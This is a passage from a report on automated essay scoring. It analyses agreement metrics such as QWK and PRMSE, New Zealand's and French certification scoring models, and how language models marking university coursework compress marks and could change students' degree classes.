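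PRMSE also assumes that the markers' errors are random and unrelated to the quality of the essay. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, mention a test question with a QWK of .86 and a PRMSE of only .25. If the errors were random, a single set of marks could not produce both figures. They probably came from different essays, or from different versions of the marks, such as rounded and unrounded ones. When PRMSE conflicts with the other measures, the institution should check its data before concluding that the machine marks poorly.

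Even a well-estimated PRMSE can stay high despite some errors that matter to students. An overall shift in the marks lowers it only by the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations of true scores, so marking everyone 0.3 standard deviations too low would reduce PRMSE by just 0.09. PRMSE can also favour marks compressed towards the middle, because such marks are rarely far wrong. If the human markers in the example correlated at 0.80, correcting the machine's average and reducing the standard deviation of its marks from 0.79 to about 0.70 would maximise PRMSE, raising it from 0.73 to 0.76. These changes would probably also deny the top band to even more students.

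### The 2012 thresholds

Large testing programmes still judge their machines mainly by a set of guidelines from David Williamson and two colleagues at ETS. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, wrote them for machines that complement human marking in high-stakes tests. Casabianca and colleagues give the figures:

- QWK or correlation between machine and human marks is at least 0.70.
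- Agreement between machine and human is less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans. Researchers call this gap "degradation".
- The standardised mean difference is less than 0.15 in either direction, and similar limits often apply to groups of students.

These measures are in everyday use. The Texas Education Agency (2024), for example, uses exact agreement, QWK and the standardised mean difference to evaluate the engine that marks its state school tests.

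The invented machine passes on QWK (0.77), correlation (0.78) and mean difference (−0.14), although it gives a lower band to most of the students who had earned the top one. The pass on mean difference is uncertain, because with only 100 essays the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.27 to −0.01. The example has no second human marker, so it can't show whether the machine passes on degradation. The machine would pass if two human markers agreed at a QWK of 0.80, a gap of 0.03, but fail if they agreed at 0.90, a gap of 0.13.

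The 0.70 threshold is largely a convention. Casabianca and colleagues trace it to the idea that the machine should account for about half the variance in human marks, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. ETS says that testing organisations also commonly use 0.70 as the minimum for agreement between human markers, and that its experience suggests the threshold has prevented serious problems. Neither explanation justifies treating a machine at 0.71 as safe for students and one at 0.69 as unsafe.

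The threshold is also stricter when human markers agree less with each other. To estimate how much of the variance in true scores a machine accounts for, researchers square its correlation with the human marks and divide by the correlation between two humans. If both correlations are 0.70, the machine accounts for 70% of that variance, as much as one human marker does. If the humans correlate at 0.90, a machine at 0.70 accounts for only 54%, against 90% for a human, and would fail the limit on degradation.

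The limit on degradation is easy to meet when the human markers are poor. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the same machine agreed with the humans better than they agreed with each other, by 0.05 to 0.30. The margin was largest where the humans were least consistent, so an institution could make its machine look better by training its markers less.

ETS doesn't treat any threshold as a pass or fail on its own. It also suggests ranges for PRMSE. Above 0.95, a machine's marks are interchangeable with human ones for most purposes. Below 0.70, they offer very little evidence that the machine measures what the rubric describes. In between, the standard should depend on how much the case for the machine relies on agreement, how the institution uses the marks, and how much harm an error could do. For the five-point writing task described above, ETS judged that 0.75 would have been acceptable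 because the programme averaged each machine mark with a human one and had years of experience with a similar engine. A university that let a new language model mark alone would have neither safeguard, so it should aim much closer to 0.95.

Casabianca and colleagues tested what happens when PRMSE falls below 0.70. They added noise to a machine's marks on one question from an English-language test for schoolchildren, where its PRMSE had been .986, and recalculated the results of 11,532 pupils. On a shortened version of the test, where the question was worth 8.7% of the marks, the machine's original marks put 98.8% of pupils at the same performance level as a human marker's did. When noise lowered PRMSE to .46, the figure fell to 90.0%. On the full test, where the question was worth less than 5% of the marks, it was 96.8% with the same noise. The researchers suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70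 unless other evidence supports using the machine.

Their results also show that machines with almost the same PRMSE can affect students very differently. On the short test, marks that were too spread out had a PRMSE of .68 and left 98.7% of pupils at the same level. Marks that were too generous had a PRMSE of .66 and left only 92.2% at the same level. These errors affected one question on one test, and the other questions diluted their effect. A university essay can count for half or all of a module, so errors of the same relative size would probably change more results.

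### How high agreement can go

A machine can agree with human markers more closely than they agree with each other, although researchers have often treated agreement between two humans as the upper limit. Both human marks contain error, so replacing one of them with a perfect machine's mark removes one source of disagreement. If the markers are equally good and their errors are random, the correlation between a perfect machine and one marker is the square root of the correlation between two markers.

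Uto works out what this means when researchers compare a machine with the average of two human marks, as they often do. He calculates a "theoretical ceiling", which is the QWK of a perfect machine, and a "human-like ceiling", which is the QWK of a machine whose errors are as large as one human's. Both assume that the machine's marks have the same average and spread as the human ones:

theoretical ceiling = √(reliability of the two-marker average)

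human-like ceiling = √(reliability of one marker × reliability of the two-marker average)

| Correlation between two humans | Perfect machine with one human | Perfect machine with the average of two | Human-like machine with the average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The less consistent the markers are, the further their agreement with each other falls below what a machine could reach with one of them. The 0.70 threshold also has a weakness, because even a perfect machine can miss it. If markers correlate at 0.47, the lowest figure Laming found in a UK university exam, a perfect machine would reach only 0.69 against a single marker.

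Uto checked the theory by simulating 1,000 essays with known true scores on a scale from 0 to 10. When the markers' errors had a standard deviation of 2 marks, QWK between two markers was 0.68. QWK between a perfect machine and the markers' average was 0.89, compared with the 0.90 predicted by the formula.

He then applied the ceilings to two sets of real essays. On the Hewlett essays, human markers agreed with each other at an average QWK of .75, while the human-like ceiling was .81 and the theoretical ceiling .93. A standard neural network reached .75 and a stronger one .82. The other set contained essays by learners of English, which humans had marked separately for six qualities such as grammar and vocabulary. Human agreement on these was .50, the human-like ceiling .58 and the theoretical ceiling .82. The standard network reached .54 and a stronger system .69. Both systems therefore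 exceeded human agreement on the learners' essays, but even the better one was well below the theoretical ceiling, so human agreement was not the limit of what a system could achieve. The results for the stronger systems come from slightly different tests, so the comparison is approximate.

In the TOEFL comparison, the average of the GPT-4 and e-rater scores reached the ceiling. The two humans correlated at .70, so a perfect machine would correlate at .84 with either of them, and the systems' average correlated at .84 with the second human. The two systems together are unlikely to have been free of error. With only 123 responses, chance may have raised the figure, or the systems may have shared some scoring tendencies with that marker.

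A machine that reaches the level of agreement expected of a human marker isn't necessarily as safe as one, because the calculation compares only the size of their errors and assumes that both make errors at random.

Uto also warns that the real ceiling may be lower if markers err in the same direction. He relied on the usual two-marker data and gave no margins of error for his estimates. He hasn't yet checked how well the method works on very coarse scales or when most marks fall at one end of the scale. Shared errors are probably the most serious of these problems for an institution, because a machine trained on the marks can learn them. If every marker favours length, the machine will learn to reward it, and its agreement with them will rise.

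## How close trained systems come on standardised tests

Automated scores tend to match human marks most closely when the system has trained on thousands of marked answers to the same test. One of the best-documented examples is a school writing test in New Zealand, which counts towards the literacy requirement for the country's main school qualification. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) built its own scoring model in 2024 and first used it for live marking in May 2026, according to its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

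### New Zealand's writing test

Each student writes two pieces, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. Each piece gets a mark from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria: accuracy (grammar, spelling and punctuation), content, language (whether the wording suits the purpose and audience) and structure. The four marks add up to a total out of 16.

The model is a neural network that NZQA trained on human-marked answers from earlier sittings. It has two versions, one for each length of answer, so that length doesn't distort the marks.

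NZQA commissioned the New Zealand Council for Educational Research to check the results. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, compared machine and human marks on 32,406 answers from the first event of 2026:

| | Exact match | Within one mark | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single criterion (0–4) | 79.6% | 99.8% | 0.763 |
| Total (0–16) | 40.1% | 84.5% | 0.872 |

Exact agreement is lower on the total score because small differences on four criteria add up and the scale has more possible scores. QWK is higher because most differences were small and the model ranked the answers much as the human markers did.

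These figures come from the roughly 30% of scripts that people re-marked, which NZQA chose because they were difficult or important, so they don't estimate agreement across all scripts. About 10,000 were near the pass mark, about 5,500 had been flagged by the system, and up to 1,000 had very high or very low machine marks. The human markers could not see the machine's marks. Difficult scripts probably lower exact agreement, but the flagged ones include some very weak answers, which widen the range of marks and can raise QWK. QWK across all scripts could therefore be higher or lower than 0.763.

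The sample also contained a great many 3s. On content, human markers gave a 3 to 74% of the answers, so a machine that gave every answer a 3 would have matched them 74% of the time. The model managed 83%. Adding up the tables of marks that Dong and Darr published for the four questions (two in each of two weeks) shows where it went wrong on content:

| Human mark for content | Answers | Machine lower | Machine the same | Machine higher |
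|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | – | 66% | 34% |
| 1 | 1,690 | 19% | 64% | 17% |
| 2 | 4,081 | 10% | 38% | 53% |
| 3 | 24,071 | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| 4 | 2,324 | 48% | 52% | – |

The model raised more than half of the answers that human markers gave a 2 and lowered nearly half of those they gave a 4, almost always to a 3. This compression barely shows in the overall figures because there are so many 3s. Some of these differences will be errors by the human markers, since each answer in the comparison had only one human mark.

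Accuracy, which covers grammar and spelling, was the weakest criterion, with a QWK of 0.645 to 0.705 depending on the question. The model mostly had trouble telling a 2 from a 3. It gave a 2 to 41% of the answers that a human had given a 3, and a 3 to 15% of those that a human had given a 2. The model may have done worst on accuracy because human marks for it were split more evenly between 2 and 3, which put far more answers near the line between them.

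The model also distinguished less between the criteria than people did. Its marks for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human marks. A student with good ideas and poor organisation would probably get similar marks from the model for both. This matters more for feedback than for the total, because the model's three marks contain little separate information.

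On average, the model's total marks were 0.29 of a mark lower than the human totals. That is a standardised difference of −0.12, within the usual limit of 0.15, although the difference on one of the four questions was −0.19. Only 254 of nearly 130,000 pairs of criterion marks differed by two or more. Reviewers examined six large disagreements from 2025 and found that part of the student's text had gone missing before the model marked it.

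### Comparing the model with a second marker

An earlier review covered the first event of 2025, when NZQA still used a commercial system for live marking and was testing its own model alongside it. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, found a mean QWK of 0.717 for the new model, which they described as better than typical agreement between two people, estimated at about 0.6. They took that estimate from published research and a trial of a different writing test, not from double marking of these scripts.

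The benchmark probably doesn't apply to New Zealand's markers. If two markers' scores correlated at 0.6 and their errors were independent, a perfect machine's scores would correlate with either marker's at only 0.77. The model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.83 in the earlier review and 0.80 in the later one, so the markers' scores probably correlate at more than 0.6 on these scripts, or the model has learned errors that the markers share. Double marking would show how closely the markers agree, and Dong and Darr suggest considering it for a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts.

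The new model seems better than the commercial one. NZQA reported that in May 2025 the commercial system gave exactly the same mark as human markers 64.9% of the time. The new model reached 79.7% on answers from the same event, but the reviewers had merged the marks 0 and 1, which makes matching slightly easier. They also had to assume that the model hadn't trained on those answers.

Agreement on marks is also a poor guide to how often human and machine markers would agree on a pass, and Dong and Darr don't report that figure for 2026. In a September 2024 pilot, before NZQA adopted its own model, they agreed on whether a student had passed about 80% of the time, across some 35,000 responses (NZQA, 2025). This was despite almost all the individual marks being within one point of the human marks. For comparison, NZQA cited human agreement of 87% in checks on its end-of-year exams and 75% in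 moderation of work marked by schools. Those are different assessments, so they give only a rough idea of how often two people would disagree about a pass on this one.

### Results for groups of students in New Zealand

Dong and Darr found no large differences in how closely the model agreed with human markers across groups. In 2026 exact agreement was 80.7% for Māori students and 79.1% for others, 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific students, and 80.1% for both boys and girls. The figures for socio-economic groups appear to be from the previous event, since the numbers of answers match that event's totals.

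On average, human markers gave Pacific students slightly lower marks than other students on all four questions, by 0.07 to 0.12 of a mark per criterion. The machine widened this gap to between 0.10 and 0.16. It also slightly widened the gaps between Māori and non-Māori students, and between students at schools facing the most and the fewest socio-economic barriers, on every question.

The effects are small. The largest widening was 0.055 of a mark per criterion, or about a fifth of a mark on the total out of 16, and the largest in the previous event was 0.13. But the effects went in the same direction each time, so NZQA has good reason to keep monitoring them. These comparisons would not reveal any bias that the human markers and the model share. Gender was also unknown for nearly half of the answers.

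### French language certification

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) compares machines with a better human standard. It studies the TCF, a French-language test that people take for purposes such as naturalisation and immigration to Canada. Two people independently place each piece of writing on a six-level scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (very advanced), and a third marks it if they differ by more than one level.

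The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 27,683 essays. All eight used a French-language neural network, and seven also used measured features such as the number of errors and the variety of words. The best one fed the network's probability for each level, along with the features, into a second program that assigned the level.

They then tested the models on a further 961 essays, each with between 9 and 55 human markers. These essays reflected the mix of levels in the real test, whereas the first set had roughly equal numbers at each level. To see how well an individual marker would do, the researchers picked two markers at random for each essay and compared the level each one gave with the level from the whole group.

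| | Exact level | Within one level | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First set (two markers per essay)** | | | |
| Best model | 60% | 99% | 0.89 |
| Human markers | 75% | 98% | 0.91 |
| **Second set (at least nine markers)** | | | |
| Best model | 67% | 99% | 0.92 |
| First human marker | 59% | 96% | 0.88 |
| Second human marker | 65% | 96% | 0.89 |

Human markers outperform the models in the first set largely because their own marks determined the official level. The two markers agreed on about half the essays, and the level they agreed on became the official one, so both were automatically right. In the second set, each marker had little influence on the official level, and the best model beat both individual markers on every measure. Three other models also beat them on QWK, but got the exact level slightly less often than the second marker (63% or 64%, against 65%).

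This is some of the strongest evidence that a trained system can mark more accurately than one qualified person, but Wilkens and colleagues warn against calling the models superhuman. The correct level in the second set was itself a human judgement, and a model trained on thousands of essays marked by many people can avoid the quirks of any one marker. The real test also uses two markers per piece, and the researchers didn't compare the best model with the average of two markers.

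The models also had troubling weaknesses. In the first set, the best model placed 56% of C2 essays at C1 and only about 40% at the correct level. It did much better on C2 essays in the second set, so unreliable human marks may partly explain the errors. The model also seemed to rely heavily on spelling. It gave an A1 to one essay that humans placed at B1 for its fluency and sentence structure. Another writer typed "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A French speaker could read the essay easily, but the model marked it far too low.

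The researchers found no bias in the second set by gender, task type or the language candidates normally used. In the first set, they found small differences by language and task among essays on which the two markers had disagreed by two levels. The organisation that runs the test now uses an automated engine alongside human markers, who can spot problems the model cannot, such as an off-topic answer.

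### The Hewlett competition

Claims that machines could match human markers attracted wide attention in 2012, when the Hewlett Foundation ran a demonstration of existing scoring systems before its open competition. Eight companies and a university team scored more than 16,000 essays. One of the organisers wrote in Education Week (2012) that the demonstration had proved "conclusively" that automated scoring was fast, accurate and cheap. Quillen (2012) reported in *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced* that the competition's $100,000 went to three teams with backgrounds in fields such as particle physics and data analysis.

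Critics mainly questioned what the marks measured. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) argues that Shermis and Hamner never defined the writing ability their study was supposed to test. He adds that half of the samples were single paragraphs rather than essays. Closer agreement with the human marks can't answer the first objection.

### How much results vary for language models

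The New Zealand and French systems were trained on large numbers of marked answers. General language models often get only a prompt, and their results vary far more. Li and colleagues brought together 65 studies. In the 38 for which they could code QWK, agreement with human markers ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. For another 22 they used correlations, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Many results were below the usual 0.70 threshold.

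Agreement could vary almost as much within a single study. In one, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and set of essays. In another, correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.83 across models. Li and colleagues didn't calculate an overall average because the studies used different statistics and reported them in different ways. Some studies reported only their best result, which makes the models look better than they would in normal use.

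Agreement tended to be higher with a detailed rubric, example essays and a standard dataset such as the Hewlett essays, and lower with small sets of classroom work. Li and colleagues present these as observed patterns, since few of the studies tested these factors in a controlled way. The most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now well out of date, so the review is a poor guide to how well the best current models mark. It is more useful as a warning that a good result from one study may not hold for other essays or prompts.

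Li and colleagues left out neural networks of the kind that New Zealand trained. According to Uto, several studies have found that such networks still tend to outperform prompted language models when there are enough marked essays to train them on.

### When agreement is high

One thing that makes close agreement easier on both the New Zealand and French tests is that the task stays much the same. New Zealand changes its questions, so the model had to mark answers to questions it had never seen, but the lengths, criteria and age of the students stay the same. The French essays answered 852 different questions, but only three types of task. New questions can still lower agreement. Wilkens and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which QWK was 0.225 lower when a system didn't train separately on each question. Dong and Darr do not assume that New Zealand's model would work for other subjects.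 Each would need its own training data and its own tests of accuracy and fairness.

Both systems also had a large supply of marked work from the test itself. After the late 2025 event, NZQA selected about 12,000 human-marked answers for retraining, taking a larger share from the extremes of the scale. Agreement improved on most measures at the next event, though Dong and Darr can't separate the effect of retraining from changes in the questions, students, markers and choice of scripts. A university module with 150 students a year, each writing one essay, would take 80 years to collect 12,000 essays.

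Finally, the scales were short, with five points per criterion in New Zealand and six levels in France. Exact agreement in New Zealand had already fallen to 40% on the total, which was out of 16. Machine and human totals typically differed by 1.2 marks, about half the standard deviation of the human totals. If the marks on a university module had a standard deviation of 10, the equivalent difference would be about five marks, or half the width of a degree class. Universities seldom have any of these advantages. Corsi and colleagues found that agreement on undergraduate coursework depended on the model, the prompt and the institution.

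## How close language models come on university coursework, and what that does to degree classes

When a lecturer asks a general language model to mark an essay, the model has usually seen none of the department's earlier marking. Corsi and colleagues tested this kind of marking on 761 psychology degree assignments from Cambridge (133), Manchester Metropolitan University (456) and Nottingham (172).

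The assignments at the three universities averaged between 1,325 and 1,730 words. Cambridge supplied exam essays, and the other two supplied coursework, including research reports and case studies. According to the University of Cambridge, students submitted the work between 2022 and 2025. Lecturers had already marked it as part of the degree, and each university allowed them only certain marks. A lecturer awarding a 2:1, for example, could give 62, 65 or 68.

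In March 2026 the researchers had three models mark the work: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. None of them saw any marked examples. The researchers wrote 27 prompts, which combined three choices in every possible way:

- Rubric: none, a one-line description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric.
- Information about marks: none, the share of work that usually gets each class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle.
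- Method: give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

They tried every prompt on a random fifth of the work, picked the most accurate one for each model, and used those prompts to mark the other 608 assignments. They also combined the three models' marks, for example by averaging them with more weight on the models that had been more accurate at that university.

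### Agreement at the three universities

| Best result from any model or combination | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
| Rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Average error, in marks | 5.0 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Same degree class as the lecturer | 63% | 57% | 37% |
| *For comparison: share of work with a 2:1* | *53%* | *about 50%* | *36%* |

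No model was best at all three universities. Among the single models, GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge but the lowest at the other two, so a good result at one university would have been a poor guide to which model another should use.

The agreement on degree class is less impressive than it looks. At Cambridge, 53% of the work had a 2:1, so a machine that gave every student a 65 would have matched the lecturer's class 53% of the time. The best result was only ten percentage points higher. At Manchester Met it was about one point higher. (The Nottingham share comes from the small sample that the researchers used to choose prompts, so it is approximate.)

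At Cambridge, the best rank correlation was within the range that Laming found for pairs of human markers, 0.47 to 0.72. The best correlation at Nottingham was at the bottom of that range, and the best at Manchester Met was below it.

When Corsi and colleagues adjusted for the mix of marks, it explained only 12% of the difference in average error between Manchester Met and Cambridge. The models were generally less accurate on work marked outside the 60s, which made up 64% of the work at Manchester Met and 47% at Cambridge. Even on work marked in the 60s by lecturers, the combined models were wrong by 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking could each be responsible, but the study can't separate them. At Manchester Met, the type of assignment affected the direction of the errors more than their size. On average,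 the models marked research reports 6.0 marks too low and essays 1.4 too low.

Because the results varied so much, OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the same project, advises each university to test a system on its own assignments before using it.

### How much the prompt mattered

Gemini was the most sensitive to its prompt. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5.

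The full rubric did not improve any model's accuracy and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. Telling the models how many students usually got each class reduced the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It did not improve GPT's accuracy and lowered its marks, which were already too low, by another 0.9. Adding the warning about bunched marks made Claude slightly less accurate and did not improve the other models.

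Prompts also transferred poorly between universities. The prompt that worked best for Gemini overall ranked 18th of 27 prompts at Cambridge, but the researchers compared prompts on only 27 assignments there, so chance may explain much of that ranking.

### Compression towards the low 60s

All three models compressed the marks at all three universities. When a lecturer's marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the combined machine marks typically differed by only 2.7. In statistical terms, the line that best predicts the machine mark from the human mark has a slope of 0.27, where 1 would mean that machine marks rose in step with human ones. The average machine mark was 60.9, and the errors grew towards both ends of the scale:

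| Lecturer's mark | Average machine error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

Part of this pattern comes from noise in the human marks, because lecturers will have given some Firsts to 2:1 work they happened to like. Even a perfect machine would mark those pieces lower. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.47, the bottom of Laming's range, a 10-point difference in human marks would become 4.7 points on average in a perfect machine's marks. At 0.93, the top of Dracup's range, it would become 9.3 points. The difference in the models' marks was 2.7 points, so noise in the human marks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

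### What compression does to a degree class

Random errors partly cancel over a degree. If they have a standard deviation of 5 marks on each essay, the error in the average of 20 equally weighted essays has a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √20, or about 1.1 marks. Compression doesn't average out, because it lowers a strong student's mark on nearly every essay.

The results from Corsi and colleagues make it possible to estimate the effect. The human marks in their test averaged about 63.5, so the fitted line is:

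expected machine mark = 60.9 + 0.27 × (human mark − 63.5)

If the same line holds for a student's average, a student whose lecturers' marks average 72 would average about 63 from the machine (60.9 + 0.27 × 8.5) and graduate with a 2:1 instead of a First. To get a First from the machine, a student would need an average of about 97 from the lecturers.

The assumption that the line holds for averages probably makes the loss look too large. Noise in the human marks flattens the line for single assignments, but over a whole degree that noise mostly cancels out. A student who averages 72 over 20 essays is much more certain to be a First-class student than an essay with a single mark of 72 is to be First-class work. Machine averages should therefore follow human averages more closely than machine marks follow human marks on one essay. Dividing the slope by the reliability of the human marks gives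 a rough correction. With the lowest reliability, 0.47, the slope becomes 0.57:

| Average from lecturers | Machine average, slope 0.27 | Machine average, slope 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (Third) | 55.9 (2:2) | 50.4 (2:2) |
| 55 (2:2) | 58.6 (2:2) | 56.1 (2:2) |
| 65 (2:1) | 61.3 (2:1) | 61.8 (2:1) |
| 72 (First) | 63.2 (2:1) | 65.7 (2:1) |
| 80 (First) | 65.4 (2:1) | 70.3 (First) |

The student with 72 loses the First under either assumption. Even if the university added back the 2.6 marks by which machine scores were too low on average, the student's average would be 65.8 with the flatter slope and 68.3 with the steeper one, both still a 2:1. The slope would then have to be at least 0.77 for the student to keep the First.

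These figures describe a degree that a machine marks from start to finish. If it marked only one 20-credit module in the final year, worth a ninth of the degree, the student's average would fall from 72 to about 71.

Corsi and colleagues also didn't follow individual students across their degrees, and the slope might differ for a single university. Because the assignments came from volunteers, the table can't show what share of students would lose a First. If a machine marked a particular student's style too low, it would make similar errors on every essay by that student, so averaging would not remove them.

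Compression raises weak students' marks, which makes the marks a poor basis for deciding who can progress. On the fitted line, work that a lecturer would fail with a mark of 35 gets about 53 from the language model. The failing work in the study came only from Manchester Met, so this estimate is less certain than those for the middle of the scale.

### Why combining and rescaling the marks did not solve the problem

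Universities often use a second marker to catch the first marker's errors, and combining several models could do the same if their errors were independent. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, a weighted average of the models was not reliably more accurate than the best single model. It was useful mainly because nobody had to guess which model would be best.

All three models marked too high, or all three too low, on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. That comparison exaggerates how much bias they share, because errors in the human marks also make the models appear to err together. If a lecturer had marked an essay ten points too high, three models that marked it perfectly would all appear to have marked it too low. But all three models also compressed the range of marks, so averaging their marks would not correct the compression.

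The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with lecturers, so agreement between models isn't a safe sign that a mark is right. The researchers also asked the models for confidence ratings, but higher ratings did not go with smaller errors. Claude usually gave a rating of about 60 out of 100, GPT about 77 and Gemini about 88.

Random variation between runs doesn't explain the errors either. When each model marked 165 assignments five times, Claude and Gemini each gave at least 98% of them the same class every time, and GPT did so for 87%.

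Corsi and colleagues then tried to correct the marks. Claude was consistently harsh, so adding 3.9 to every mark it gave reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Compression was harder to remove. The researchers multiplied each mark's distance from the average by 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the university, to give the marks the same spread as human marks. This raised Claude's QWK from 0.39 to 0.49, but its average error went back up to 7.6.

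Stretching the machine's compressed scale enlarges its errors along with the real differences between essays. Suppose the machine's average mark is 61, and it gives 66 to an essay that should have got 63 on that compressed scale. Doubling each mark's distance from 61 turns the 66 into 71 and the 63 into 65. The error grows from 3 marks to 6, and the essay gets a First it didn't deserve.

The underlying problem is that the models did not rank the work well enough. If machine marks correlate with human marks at only 0.5, the marks that minimise squared error are heavily compressed, and a 10-point difference between human marks becomes, on average, a 2.5-point difference between machine marks (0.5² × 10). The models' marks were compressed by about this much. The researchers also chose their prompts by squared error, which may have favoured more compressed marks. To spread the marks out without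 making them less accurate, a university would need a machine that ranked the work better.

### Which features of the writing the marks followed

Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary, spelling errors and sentence structure. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, while the combined machine marks correlated with 20.

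Many of the features overlap, so the researchers reduced them to six broader ones. These six and the university together accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks and 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks. The human figure is lowered by noise in the marks. At a reliability of 0.47 for the human marks, the features and the university would account for about 24% of the variation in true scores, still clearly less than for the models.

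Lecturers and models both tended to give higher marks to work that was longer, richer in information and more varied in vocabulary, but only the models' marks also rose with sentence complexity. A student who writes plainly could therefore lose marks for something that the lecturers did not seem to reward or penalise. This difference was not the same everywhere. At Nottingham, fewer than half of the features were more strongly linked to the machine marks than to the human marks.

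These are correlations, so they can't establish that complex sentences raised the marks. The features also don't explain most of the variation in human marks. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, but some probably reflects judgements about argument and evidence that simple measures of language miss.

### Other coursework studies

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found even stronger compression. They had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The essays were about 1,500 words long and chosen from across the range of marks. In some trials, the models received only the rubric and the essays, while in others they also received human markers' marks, with or without their feedback.

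For every 10 extra points the human marker gave, the models gave only about 0.4 of a point more. On average, the models would give about 66 to an essay the human marked at 50, and about 67 to one marked at 80. Each essay had only one human mark, so noise in those marks will also have weakened the relationship, but it can hardly explain why the models' marks rose so little.

Giving the models human marks and feedback brought only modest and inconsistent improvements, which suggests that a few local examples would not necessarily have solved the larger study's problems. However, Kay and colleagues used models that were older or less capable than today's best, and they tried only a few ways of supplying the examples.

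Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported a gap of 40 marks on one essay for a single criterion, organisation. The models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it, still enough to move a student by two degree classes.

An AI system's marks can differ from human marks even when the human markers agree closely with each other. In *Can AI Grade Like a Human?*, Zacharis and Papadakis (2025) had two people and an AI system independently mark 91 essays from teacher education courses at two Greek universities. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the two people scored 0.88 with each other, while the AI system scored 0.41 with one of them and 0.28 with the other. Its marks were 2.7 to 3.3 points too high on average, and it also overmarked weak work and undermarked strong work. Because the two people agreed so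 closely, inconsistency in their marks can't explain much of the gap.

Wut, Chan and Wong (2026) report a more encouraging result, with small differences between AI marks and an educator's on 126 business assignments. But their test compared average marks, so it could not detect whether the AI marks were compressed into a narrower range.

### Why some studies find machines harsh and others find them generous

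The models in the three-university study were too harsh on average, while those in the bioscience and Greek studies were usually too generous. Compression explains part of this. On the line from Corsi and colleagues, machine and human marks match at about 60. If the line stayed the same, the same machine would mark a class whose true average was 55 about 4 points too high, and a class averaging 68 about 6 points too low.

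Some models also mark more severely than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared 12 models on Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000. Their correlations with human marks were all between .47 and .56, but the average marks from the most and least severe models differed by 219 points, equivalent to about 22 marks on a 100-mark university scale. Replacing a model with a newer version moved the average by up to 133 points, so a result may not hold for the same product a few months later.

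Changing the prompt can change whether a model marks above or below humans. In the bioscience study, GPT-5.1 marked 3.6 points below the human average when it had just the rubric and an essay, but 7.3 points above it when it marked the same essays one after another in a single chat. Kay and colleagues couldn't explain the change.

A model that looks harsh beside a generous lecturer might look fair beside a strict one, so a finding that AI marks are too high or too low is of little use to another university. That university would have to measure the difference with its own markers, model and prompt. Studies find compression more consistently, although its size also varies.

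### Newer models and local marks

Companies have since replaced the models Corsi and colleagues tested. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested some later ones on American school essays marked from 1 to 6. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734 without any marked examples. Two human markers typically reach 0.745 on essays from this collection.

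This is considerably better than older models did on similar essays, but the result comes from only 50 essays. The true figure for Fable 5.1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. School essays of about 350 words are also an easier test than a psychology report, and a model can have a high QWK and still make errors in the top band. The newest models may compress coursework marks less, but these results aren't enough to tell.

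Rangel and Davalos reported results for 18 openly downloadable models, which marked 1,000 essays each. The best reached 0.604, and all of them compressed the marks. Essays that human markers gave a 6 averaged 4.0 from the models, and essays given a 1 averaged 2.15. Larger models weren't reliably better.

The researchers used 100 human-marked essays to set new boundaries between the marks. With these boundaries, the average of the three best models reached a QWK of only 0.621. Adding essay length raised it to 0.758, about as high as agreement between two human markers. Essay length alone reached 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models achieved without correction.

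The result fits the failed attempts to rescale coursework marks. Moving the boundaries helped little, and most of the gain came from adding essay length, which the models had underused. But length is a poor thing to reward, and it would probably help less at university, where most students write close to a word limit. A university would need other information that improved the ranking and that it could justify using to students.

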